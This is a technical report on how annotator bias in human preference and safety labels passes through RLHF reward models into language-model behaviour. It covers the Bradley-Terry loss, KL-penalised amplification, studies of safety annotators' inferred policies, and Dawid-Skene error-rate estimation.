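# Annotator bias and distorted categories in human preference data for reward models

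## How a preference label becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. People compare a model's answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the first model then trains to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers use RLHF because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The people who compare answers are called annotators. Some are contractors with pages of instructions, some vote on a public website without pay, and some are chatbot users who click on the reply they prefer. Developers also use AI models as annotators. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the mix of human and AI labels behind the newest models is not public.

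Annotator bias in this setting is a systematic gap between the labels annotators give and the labels the developer's criteria would produce. For example, an annotator may mark an answer as unsafe when the developer's policy allows it, or mistake a confident tone for correctness. Such a gap is a label distortion. Label noise, by contrast, is random error, such as a misclick, that favours no particular kind of answer. The difference matters because later stages of training treat the two very differently.

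### From prompt to label

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, includes two answers to a user who wants help understanding how a US presidential election works. One answer admits ignorance and suggests a Google search. The other claims to have done the search and explains the Electoral College at some length, but it gives the number of electors as 270 (actually 538) and the votes needed to win as 250 (actually 270). Anthropic's researchers wrote both answers for a test and marked the admission of ignorance as the better one.

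If an annotator compares this pair, the resulting record contains the prompt, the two answers and a mark against the chosen one. The screen may collect more. Anthropic's let annotators say how strongly they preferred an answer, but Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. Lambert points out that "chosen" means only better than the alternative on the screen, so both answers can be wrong. The record also leaves out the annotator's reasons, so an annotator who picked the long answer because it looked thorough produces the same record as one who picked it because they believed the figures.

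Developers collect such records in bulk. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early model of this kind. A team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 training prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. OpenAI spread the work across the team and, to save money, collected only one contractor's judgement on most comparisons.

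### What "helpful" means on paper and in practice

The intended taxonomy is the set of criteria that a developer writes down. In OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluations, a helpful answer follows the user's intention, uses clear language, answers the question the user meant to ask, asks for clarification if the request is too confusing, and does not ramble. Where the instructions don't cover something, annotators fall back on a default taxonomy, the everyday meaning of a word such as "helpful". At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues deliberately let crowdworkers largely decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, hoping that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with closer checks. The applied taxonomy is the set of categories and weights that an annotator's labels show they used, whatever the instructions said, and it is the only one of the three that reaches the reward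 model.

An annotator can apply different categories from the intended ones by drawing a boundary in a different place. For example, OpenAI's instructions count a request for clarification as "helpful", but an annotator who regards it as a failure to answer does not.

Annotators can also substitute one criterion for another. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only answers that were both honest and helpful, yet the workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that led nowhere. They probably treated a link as a sign of accuracy because noticing one is easier than checking it. Bai and colleagues had not expected the workers to do much fact-checking.

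Finally, an annotator may apply every criterion but weigh them differently. Under OpenAI's evaluation rules, truthfulness and harmlessness usually outrank helpfulness, except when one answer is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, and the subject is not high-stakes. The label for the election pair then depends on whether a wrong count of electors is a slight error. For the training labels, though, OpenAI had told its contractors to put helpfulness first, which favors the long answer however serious that error is. A contractor who kept the training priorities during evaluation would have consistently favored helpfulness, even while understanding every term correctly.

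Agreement rates are not enough to establish whether preference labels are distorted. OpenAI's training contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Only Anthropic's figure compares annotators with the developer, and some of that disagreement may be legitimate difference of opinion. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) distinguish reliability (whether a measurement can be repeated) from validity (whether it captures the right concept), and warn that annotators can agree with one another while misreading the concept in the same way.

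### From labels to scores

The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward $r$. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says this number has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface they used.

A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores with the choices. The probability that annotators prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the two rewards:

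$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of one unit gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the probability.

Training consists of adjusting the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

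$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

If the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, the loss is close to zero and the training step barely changes the rewards. If it scores below, the loss is large, and the training step raises the chosen answer's reward and lowers the rejected answer's. When a share $p$ of the labels favours A over B, the average loss is lowest where $\sigma(r(A) - r(B)) = p$, which means a reward gap of $\log(p/(1-p))$. If four annotators out of five choose the long election answer, the gap settles at 1.39 in its favour, whatever their reasons for choosing it.

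Anthropic's reward models strongly preferred the long, inaccurate answer. Labels may not be the whole cause. Bai and colleagues thought the models might have overrated a fluent answer written by a person because they had trained only on answers written by other models.

### From scores to behaviour

The last stage trains the policy, the language model that will talk to users. It starts as a copy of an existing model, $\pi_0$, and learns to earn a high reward while paying a penalty for drifting away from its starting point:

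$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to keep the policy from over-exploiting the reward model's mistakes. If optimisation runs to the end, the best policy has an exact form:

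$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

After training, the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is its starting probability times an exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. For any two answers, training multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is small, a small difference in reward becomes a large difference in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same result but writes the coefficient as the reciprocal of $\beta$, so a large value means strong pressure towards reward.

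### Noise and distortion in numbers

Suppose annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time, and one label in five is reversed by accident. A then wins $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$ of the recorded labels. The errors shrink A's lead, but A would stay ahead at any error rate below 50%.

Suppose two answers have equal merit, but one has a feature that annotators as a group like, such as an assured tone, and this preference is worth 0.2 units of reward. The favoured answer's share of the labels rises from 50% to 55%, which a developer looking through the data would hardly notice. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, however, training multiplies the odds of the policy giving that answer by $e^{0.2/0.1} = e^2$, or about 7.4. A policy that initially gave the two answers equally often ends up giving the favoured one 88% of the time.

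| Pair | Share of labels for A | Reward gap | Odds of A multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better, no errors | 80% | 1.39 | about 1,000,000 |
| A better, 20% of labels flipped | 68% | 0.75 | about 1,900 |
| Equal merit, no shared liking | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Equal merit, shared liking for A | 55% | 0.2 | 7.4 |

The last column is the odds in the labels raised to the tenth power, where ten is one divided by the coefficient. At a coefficient of 1, a policy that started at even odds would reproduce the annotators' 55%. The noisy pair fares well by this calculation, because a factor of 1,900 makes A almost certain for a policy that starts at even odds.

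Collecting more labels reduces the chance that noise reverses the majority preference. A single label on the noisy pair points the wrong way 32% of the time, while a majority of 25 independent labels does so only about 3% of the time. More labels don't remove the shrinkage from 80% to 68%, but anyone who knows the error rate can reverse it: $(0.68 - 0.2)/(1 - 2 \times 0.2) = 0.8$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of this correction for a training loss and a rule of thumb that most real annotation noise falls within error rates of 5% to 20%.

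If annotators share a bias, collecting more labels from them makes matters worse, if anything, because the bias then looks like an established fact. If each label has a 55% chance of going to the favoured of two equally good answers, that answer wins the majority of 1,001 labels 99.9% of the time. The labels may also come from very few people. When Bai and colleagues reviewed their workforce, roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's data. The correction for random flips does not help either, because the errors all go in the same direction. A developer would need to know how the annotators' categories differ from the intended ones, for instance from a confusion matrix, a table of how often an annotator gives each label to items of each true category.

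Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same reasoning to annotators whose judgement shifts under strain. Independent shifts that scatter around the target average out, but a persistent shift in one direction remains even if no annotator influences another. They propose a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but present no evidence that such shifts occur.

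Experiments that add random label errors fit the arithmetic for noise fairly well. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports on reward models trained on Anthropic's published preference data with a growing share of the labels swapped. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for one model and 33% for a larger one; in the table above, flipping 20% cuts the gap from 1.39 to 0.75. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), corrupting a quarter of the labels lowered a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 0.843 to 0.804. Noise can also bias the scores. With half the labels swapped, so that they carried no information, the scores in *Aligning to Illusions* correlated more strongly with answer length (0.39, against 0.16 with clean labels). A reward model seems to fall back on surface features when its labels carry no information.

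The factor of 7.4 depends on the assumptions that the reward model learns the liking exactly and that the policy is fully optimised. Some evidence supports the first assumption. Bai and colleagues compared their reward models' predicted probabilities with annotators' actual choices and found that the models trained on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. A reward model that predicts annotators accurately has learned their likings along with their good judgement. OpenAI's reward models also predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data nearly as well as those of contractors inside it (69.6% against 72.4%), so they had mostly learned what the contractors had in common.

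The assumption of full optimisation is more doubtful. Shapira and colleagues derive the exact formula for an idealised policy that can take on any set of probabilities. Real training at best approximates this formula, and only when it runs close to convergence. Complete optimisation would therefore produce 7.4, and a developer who stops early will see less. The starting model matters too. Shapira and colleagues prove that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it correlates with high exponentiated reward among the starting model's answers. If the starting model almost never shows the behaviour, or almost always does, there is little room for amplification.

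OpenAI's researchers suspected that an instruction to contractors had affected InstructGPT's behaviour through the labels and the reward model. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and discussed the cannonball's size, weight and density before mentioning that the pumpkin would be smashed. The instructions had told contractors to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues thought that contractors may therefore have tended to reward hedging, and that the reward model learned this preference. They offered this as a partial explanation and reported no test of it. Outsiders can rarely run such a test because, as Lambert notes, industrial RLHF is closed, and the link from the written specification through the labels to the model's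 behaviour remains largely unaudited.

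## Safety annotators who apply their own definition of unsafe

Annotators often disagree on safety labels, even though the task looks simpler than preference labeling because they judge a single answer against the developer's policy instead of comparing answers. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five AI annotators label the same answers, and every pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. The researchers then tried to infer from the labels alone what each annotator counts as unsafe, which this report calls the annotator's applied taxonomy.

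### Why annotators disagree about safety

Oesterling and colleagues trace disagreement to three sources. The first is operational failure, where an annotator misunderstands the task or does it badly, for instance by judging the user's question along with the answer. The remedy is better training and quality control. The second is policy ambiguity, where the policy's wording allows more than one reading. A ban on "offensive language", for example, leaves unclear whether a chatbot may quote a slur for educational purposes, and the remedy is a clearer policy. The third is value pluralism, where annotators hold different views of what is harmful, shaped by culture, identity and personal values. Training and clearer wording won't remove these differences, so the developer has to deliberate about whose views to accommodate and how.

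The usual practice, a majority vote, treats all three sources of disagreement alike. It can filter out a careless annotator's labels, but it also discards those of a careful annotator who belongs to a minority, and it does not clarify an ambiguous policy.

When annotators disagree, it is hard to tell whether the cause is ambiguous wording or differing values. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a principle that asks a model to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Making this vague wording precise requires deciding whose idea of equality counts, and annotators whose values conflict with that decision will go on disagreeing.

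Asking annotators for their reasons adds a lot of work to every label, and psychologists have long found that people often can't accurately report how they reached a decision. The written reasoning of AI annotators can be inaccurate in a similar way.

### Inferring a policy from labels

Oesterling and colleagues fit an annotator policy model, a small, readable model that predicts one annotator's labels. The model is meant to show which content triggers the label, whereas statistical error models estimate how often an annotator mislabels each category.

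To build a vocabulary of safety concepts, Oesterling and colleagues first prompted GPT-4o to list every word and phrase relevant to safety in the questions and chatbot answers published with safety labels in *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). They converted the phrases into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for phrases with similar meanings, and removed near-duplicates, treating any pair with a cosine similarity above 0.8 as near-duplicates. They then clustered the remaining phrases and had GPT-4o name each cluster. For example, "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This left 483 concepts.

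The next step is to decide which concepts each text contains. An embedding model measures how similar the text is to every concept, and a function called sparsemax keeps only the concepts whose similarity is above a cut-off. The cut-off depends on the text, so one text can have more concepts than another. Oesterling and colleagues tuned the function to keep about ten concepts per text on average.

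Each text is now a row of 483 ones and zeros, and every annotator has labelled the same texts. The last step fits a separate model to each annotator's labels. One version is a logistic regression whose weights cannot be negative:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j w_j c_j\Big), \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

$c_j$ is 1 if the text contains concept $j$ and 0 if not, $w_j$ is the weight the annotator appears to give that concept, and $b$ is the baseline for a text with none of the concepts. In the model fitted to GPT-4o's labels on answers about drugs and weapons, "weaponry" has a weight of 1.33 and "explosives and explosive devices" has a weight of 0.99. Together they multiply the odds of an unsafe label by $e^{2.32}$, or about ten.

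The other version is a list of rules, each made of one or more concepts. The model predicts "unsafe" if all the concepts in any one rule are present. This makes annotators easy to compare. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the concept "drug consumption methods" is enough on its own for an unsafe label, while GPT-4o's rules also require "substances" or "death and mortality".

Both versions classify a text as safe by default. Oesterling and colleagues argue that safety is one-sided, because people can list what makes a text unsafe but not everything that makes it acceptable. For example, a threat makes a text unsafe, but nobody would call a text safe because it mentions food. Forbidding negative weights prevents concepts like food from counting as evidence of safety. It also pushes $b$ below zero, so a text is classified as safe unless it contains enough evidence that it is unsafe.

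A model with non-negative weights cannot count anything in an answer's favour. This is a drawback under the BeaverTails instructions, which treat an answer to a prejudiced question as unsafe if it fails to rebut the prejudice. The model cannot give credit for the rebuttal that makes the exchange safe. It can only penalise the opposite of a rebuttal, and only if its vocabulary includes a concept such as "model complies".

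The vocabulary is itself a taxonomy that researchers chose with GPT-4o's help. Oesterling and colleagues intended the concepts to record facts, such as a mention of a weapon, and to leave the interpretation to the annotator. Many of the 483 concepts do this, but the list also includes "harm", "toxicity", "ethical violations" and "offensive content", which are already judgments. "Offensive content" has the largest weight in GPT-4o's model on WildGuardMix, a second public safety dataset, but it is unsurprising that GPT-4o considers offensive content unsafe. The list has no concept for sarcasm, so an annotator who objects to sarcastic answers will appear to object to whatever listed concepts tend to accompany sarcasm.

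### Tests on AI annotators

Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on AI annotators. They asked each annotator only whether a text was safe or unsafe, so it had to use its own default categories. The table shows how well the rule lists predicted labels on held-out texts. "Caught" is the share of an annotator's unsafe labels that the rules predicted.

| Source of labels | BeaverTails: accuracy | BeaverTails: caught | WildGuardMix: accuracy | WildGuardMix: caught |
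|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 78% | 76% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 75% | 77% | 62% |
| Qwen2-7B | 71% | 53% | 79% | 48% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73% | 47% | 80% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80% | 72% | 77% | 55% |
| Dataset's own labels | 91% | 88% | 77% | 62% |

The paper's summary gives the accuracy as over 80%. The weighted models reach that figure for three of the five AI annotators on BeaverTails, where the test covered only answers about drugs and weapons. On WildGuardMix, they reach only 74% to 79%. These are still good results for such simple models of such large ones. The "caught" columns are less encouraging, because Qwen3-4B's rules miss more than half of the BeaverTails answers it labeled unsafe and so describe less than half of its policy.

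In a second test, Oesterling and colleagues created a known difference by telling one copy of GPT-4o, "Alice", to treat weapons as safe and another, "Bob", to treat drugs as safe. They fitted a model to each set of labels and listed the concepts that appeared in only one of the models. The concepts unique to Alice's model all concerned drugs, and those unique to Bob's all concerned weapons. The method can therefore recover a large difference that matches concepts already in its vocabulary, but real annotators may differ in subtler ways.

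In a third test, Oesterling and colleagues checked whether the concepts cause the label or only correlate with it. They took answers the annotator had called unsafe, had GPT-4o make the smallest edit that would change the policy model's prediction, and gave the edited answers back to the annotator. If the policy model has identified what causes the label, the annotator's label should change too. Predictions and labels matched on a majority of the edited answers, and the researchers conclude that the models capture causes as well as correlates.

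The edits make that conclusion look too strong. In one, instructions for shipping a bomb to a friend became instructions for shipping a gift, which almost any annotator would accept whatever their policy. In another, GPT-4o left a recipe for a Molotov cocktail intact and added a note that the description was fictional, after which the annotator called it safe. This shows that disclaimers can sway the annotator, but it isn't evidence about the concepts in the policy model. Some of the rules also look like coincidences. On WildGuardMix, the rule lists for both GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B flag any text that contains the concept "vaccination", which appears in 0.5% of the data. Neither annotator is likely to regard vaccination as unsafe in itself. The few texts on the subject probably contained misinformation, so the rule predicts the label correctly without capturing the reason for it.

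### Human annotators and the DICES conversations

To study human annotators, Oesterling and colleagues used DICES, a dataset built at Google to show how safety judgements vary (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). In its conversations, people try to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In the part that Oesterling and colleagues used, 123 annotators in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations by answering 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations. A trust and safety expert also labelled every conversation, and five more experts checked the labels. These experts write Google's guidelines for annotators, so their labels represent the intended taxonomy.

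The original vocabulary could not separate what the user wrote from what the chatbot answered, so Oesterling and colleagues wrote a new list of 54 concepts for DICES. It included behaviour, such as "user: seeking validation or permission" and "model: changing the subject". They used a small language model instead of embeddings to identify the concepts in each conversation. They then fitted one rule list to each annotator's labels and another to the experts' labels, and looked for rules that appeared only in the annotator's list.

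Some annotators marked a conversation as unsafe when the user had behaved harmfully but the chatbot had answered safely. Others objected when the chatbot dodged a harmful remark instead of refusing or correcting it. A third group disliked follow-up questions on harmful topics, since a friendly question invites the user to continue. Oesterling and colleagues classify the first pattern as an operational failure and the other two as policy ambiguity. They concede that the annotators who objected to dodging had a point, because the policy did not specify whether changing the subject is an adequate response.

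In one exchange from WildGuardMix, a user asks for a story that reveals the private life of Madonna's Pilates trainer, set in a world where privacy laws don't exist. The chatbot replies that it cannot create content that violates privacy and offers other help. The AI annotators split evenly over this exchange, and the dataset's reference label is "unsafe". Nothing in the refusal is unsafe, so an annotator who chose that label was almost certainly judging the request instead of the answer.

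It is less clear whether the DICES annotators made the same mistake. The screen highlighted the chatbot's last turn as the part to judge, but Aroyo and colleagues describe the questions as checking whether "the conversation" contains harmful content, bias or misinformation. An annotator who counted the user's words may have been following the question. If so, the developer should rewrite the question, and retraining the annotator would do little good. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from error and poor task design.

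Annotators sometimes can't judge an answer without seeing the request. In one DICES conversation, the chatbot's reply, "Great! I will be here when you return!", is harmless on its own but appalling as a response to the user's message, "let's look for the lynching tree".

Two features of the data make the annotators look stricter or more careless than they were. First, the annotators never gave an overall verdict; Aroyo and colleagues counted a conversation as unsafe if an annotator answered "yes" to any of the 16 questions. If an annotator clicked "yes" by accident 1% of the time, independently on each question, about 15% of perfectly safe conversations would be labeled unsafe ($1 - 0.99^{16}$). Random errors therefore bias the label toward unsafe. Second, Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 annotators for poor work, such as suspiciously fast answers or the same label for every conversation,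 but Oesterling and colleagues report using all 123, so some of the private policies they inferred may belong to people who were barely reading.

Most of the disagreement between annotators and experts came from annotators accepting answers that the policy forbids. The majority of annotators disagreed with the experts on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% it was the reverse. The three patterns above all concern annotators who were stricter than the experts, so they explain only why some people objected to answers that the policy allows. A reward model trained on the majority's labels would learn to treat forbidden answers as safe.

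### Differences between groups

Oesterling and colleagues also grouped annotators by age, gender, education and race, and fitted rule lists to each group's majority vote. In one conversation, a user insists that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot responds warmly about the wonders of nature and asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggests tea for a cough. Annotators with a college education treated this as unsafe medical advice, but those with a high school education or less did not.

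To check that such rules reflect real differences, Oesterling and colleagues calculate what they call the unique rule contribution. For groups A and B, they take all the conversations that A calls unsafe and B calls safe, and count those that A's own rules flag and the shared rules miss:

$$\text{URC}(A,B) = \frac{\text{disagreements flagged only by A's own rules}}{\text{all conversations A calls unsafe and B calls safe}}$$

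If Millennials objected to 20 conversations that older annotators accepted, and the Millennials' own rules alone flagged eight of them, the value would be 0.4. Oesterling and colleagues find that unique rules generally identify the disagreements, though less so in comparisons between White annotators and other groups. The measure gives the share of the disagreement that the rules explain, not its size, so two groups that differ on a single conversation can still score 1.

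The rules should also be treated with caution because the dataset is small. The rule that captured the cough conversation has four conditions: false factual claims, coordinated misinformation, a user discussing a potential action, and a chatbot refusing to answer. The last condition fits badly because the chatbot in that conversation gave advice. There are 316,251 possible combinations of four from the 54 concepts and only 350 conversations, so some combination will single out almost any conversation without explaining much about why people objected to it. The weighted models seem more stable. When Oesterling and colleagues refitted them 1,000 times on random samples of the data, almost all the weights stayed stable, though they varied more in the models for racial groups.

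In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) used annotators' demographics, rather than the content of the conversations, to predict safety labels from 252 people in the United States and India. On one conversation about lynching, 36% of the 25 White annotators and 70% of the 23 Black annotators chose "unsafe". Across all 1,340 conversations, neither race nor gender alone had a clear effect after controlling for the other characteristics, but combinations of the two did. East Asian women were about 53% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than White annotators of either sex. Age had a strong effect, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. According to the text, older annotators gave fewer "safe" labels, but according to a figure caption, they gave fewer "unsafe"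 ones.

The gap on one conversation can therefore be large even when the average gap is small, and a developer who checks only averages would miss it. Oesterling and colleagues worry that a majority vote erases such differences. They find that most groups have rules for conversations that the group considered unsafe and the overall majority did not. They suggest adding these rules to the majority's list, so that an objection from any group counts. Since rules can only add to the answers counted as unsafe, the list would grow with every group added, and it would include coincidental rules along with sincere objections. The proposal also settles a question of values in favour of whoever objects, and the developer would have to defend that choice.

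Both studies describe groups and do not show that identity causes the labels. Oesterling and colleagues warn against using their findings to predict what an individual will think. They also acknowledge that their models show what annotators disagree about, but not why. An annotator who rejects follow-up questions may fear for a vulnerable user, have misread the instructions, or find the chatbot irritating, and the labels would be the same in each case.

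### Splitting harmlessness into yes/no questions

Ji and colleagues at Peking University had run into the same trouble three years earlier while building the BeaverTails dataset. They hired about 70 full-time annotators through a contractor and could meet the annotators' supervisors in person. Candidates first had to match the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a test. For the first two weeks, annotators judged in one pass whether each question and answer was safe and then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers and annotators could not agree on what makes an answer to a harmful question harmless. They differed over whether a wrong answer is harmful and how a chatbot should handle subjects such as gun control and marijuana legalisation. The researchers rejected every batch from those two weeks, and a large portion of the ranking data was unusable.

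Errors in the safety label did so much damage because BeaverTails requires every safe answer to rank above every unsafe one. If an annotator wrongly marks only the best of four answers as unsafe, that answer drops to last place, and its preference pairs with the other three are reversed.

Ji and colleagues responded by splitting the task. Annotators first decided whether the exchange posed a risk in each of 14 categories, such as privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse. An exchange was safe only if it passed all 14, and annotators ranked the answers afterwards. Agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%. Over two months, annotators' agreement with the researchers climbed from 60–70% to 88–92%, and Ji and colleagues credit much of this to replacing a rigid standard with a series of yes/no questions. (OpenAI later broke its own written safety rules into yes/no propositions too.)

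The figures can't isolate the effect of the split, because the contractor and the researchers were also discussing annotators' questions almost daily and annotators were gaining experience. The split helped less with ranking. In the larger of the two released datasets, annotators agreed with each other on 82% of safety labels but only 61% of harmlessness comparisons. Yes/no questions can help an annotator decide whether an answer is safe, but not which of two safe answers is safer.

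Written categories can also be far from the everyday meaning of "harmful". Under the BeaverTails instructions, false information counts as unsafe only if it concerns safety, law or morality. One sample answer claims that Ukraine elected its president on January 6th, 2021, and the instructions label it safe because the error endangers nobody. An annotator using their own definition could easily have marked it unsafe. The instructions also told annotators to judge the question and answer together, because a good answer can remove the risk of a bad question, whereas in DICES it was an error to judge the whole exchange.

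Ji and colleagues then used the finished data to train a reward model for helpfulness and a "cost model" for harmlessness. The cost model should give unsafe answers a positive score and safe answers a negative one. On data held out from training, the sign of its score matched the annotators' safety label 95.6% of the time, so it had learned where the annotators drew the line between safe and unsafe, whether or not they drew it in the right place.

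They also tested whether the form of the labels affects the final chatbot. With GPT-4 as judge, a policy trained with separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels beat the starting model on harmlessness in 83% of comparisons. A policy trained on a single ranking that combined the two criteria did so in 69%. The two policies also used different training algorithms, so the labels may account for only part of the gap. Neither this test nor the Apple study compares a reward model trained on the distorted labels with one trained on corrected labels. Oesterling and colleagues leave the effect on trained models to future work.

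## Estimating how each annotator uses the categories

Doctors disagree about patients much as annotators disagree about chatbots. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates when nobody knows the patients' true condition. In their data, five anaesthetists used a standard form for each of 45 patients to rate the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist rated every form three times, several weeks apart, and the others rated each form once, for a total of 315 ratings.

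Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) refitted the model to these ratings in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*. They estimate that when a patient truly belonged in category 1, the anaesthetist who rated every patient three times chose category 1 in 86% of ratings, category 2 in 10%, and categories 3 and 4 in 2% each. These figures form one row of that anaesthetist's confusion matrix, which has a row for each true category and a column for each label.

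An annotator who applied the intended taxonomy perfectly would have 100% on the diagonal of the matrix and zero everywhere else. If an annotator draws a boundary between categories in the wrong place, the errors run mostly in one direction, so the matrix shows how the annotator's taxonomy is distorted. Pullin and colleagues studied five dentists who judged from X-rays whether teeth were healthy or decayed. All five called 1,880 of the teeth healthy, but on another 789 only the fifth dentist saw decay. In the fitted matrices, the first four dentists are highly accurate on healthy teeth and less accurate on decayed ones, while the fifth is much better on decayed teeth than on healthy ones. A single accuracy score for each dentist would not show this difference. *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (Wilson, Williams and colleagues, 1980),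 which Skene co-authored, used a similar method to place ten anaesthetists on a scale from optimism to pessimism.

A matrix is only useful if the annotator's habits are stable. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and who explained each judgement. One annotator chose "neutral" more often than the others, and another chose "contradiction" more often. A classifier given a single judgement with its explanation identified the annotator 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 judgements, it was right 96% of the time. Some of that signal is writing style, but the result suggests that annotators have individual habits and that detecting them takes many labels from each person.

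### Error rates without an answer key

To calculate an annotator's error rates, one needs the true categories, and to infer the true categories from conflicting labels, one needs the error rates. Dawid and Skene's algorithm, called expectation-maximisation or EM, alternates between the two:

1. Start with a rough guess at the truth. If two of three annotators call an answer unsafe, give it a probability of 2/3 of being unsafe.
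2. Use these probabilities to estimate how common each category is and to fill in each annotator's confusion matrix.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability that each item belongs to each category.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

If $p_i(k)$ is the current probability that item $i$ belongs to category $k$, the entry in annotator $j$'s matrix for true category $k$ and label $\ell$ is

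$$C^{(j)}_{k\ell} = \frac{\text{sum of } p_i(k) \text{ over the items that } j \text{ labelled } \ell}{\text{sum of } p_i(k) \text{ over all items that } j \text{ labelled}}$$

Step 3 then multiplies the frequency of the category, $\pi_k$, by the probability that each annotator would give the label they gave, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$p_i(k) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_j C^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}$$

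where $y_{ij}$ is annotator $j$'s label for item $i$. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that annotators' errors are independent once the true category is fixed.

Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". In Pullin and colleagues' version, the seven ratings make the category almost certain for 40 of the 45 patients. One of the other five has a 60% chance of being in category 2 and a 40% chance of being in category 1.

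The method needs a lot of data because a four-point scale gives each anaesthetist 12 separate error rates. The refitted model places only one of the 45 patients in category 4. With so few cases, EM often produces error rates of exactly zero or one, which Pullin and colleagues consider implausible. Their Bayesian version starts each row of the matrix with the equivalent of about eight ratings, 60% of them correct, so that a few real ratings cannot push an estimate to zero or one.

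It also needs several annotators to label the same items. OpenAI collected only one judgement on most of its InstructGPT comparisons, so those comparisons contain no disagreements from which to estimate a matrix.

### A strict annotator in numbers

Suppose half of a set of chatbot answers are unsafe under the developer's policy. One annotator flags any answer that mentions a weapon, and has this confusion matrix:

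| True category | Labelled "unsafe" | Labelled "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 95% | 5% |
| Safe | 30% | 70% |

The annotator correctly flags 47.5% of all answers as unsafe and wrongly flags another 15%, so the flags are right $47.5/62.5 = 76\%$ of the time. The "safe" labels are right 93% of the time. If only a tenth of the answers were unsafe, the annotator's flags would be right just 26% of the time, even with the same matrix.

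The algorithm uses this asymmetry when it combines labels. Suppose two other annotators each flag 90% of unsafe answers and 5% of safe ones. If only the strict annotator flags an answer, the probability that it is unsafe is 3%. If only one of the other two flags it, the probability is 12%. A majority vote would label the answer safe in both cases.

A developer can also use the matrix to correct the total. The annotator flags 62.5% of the answers, so the true share of unsafe answers is $(0.625 - 0.30)/(0.95 - 0.30) = 50\%$. This calculation cannot identify which flagged answers are safe. To identify them, the developer would have to know that weapons trigger the flag, which the annotator policy models are meant to infer from the content.

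### Errors that annotators share

If three strict annotators each wrongly flag 30% of safe answers and their errors are independent, their majority vote wrongly flags $3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 21.6\%$ of safe answers. With 25 such annotators, it wrongly flags fewer than 2%. But if they all flag the same answers because those answers mention weapons, the majority vote wrongly flags 30% however many people vote.

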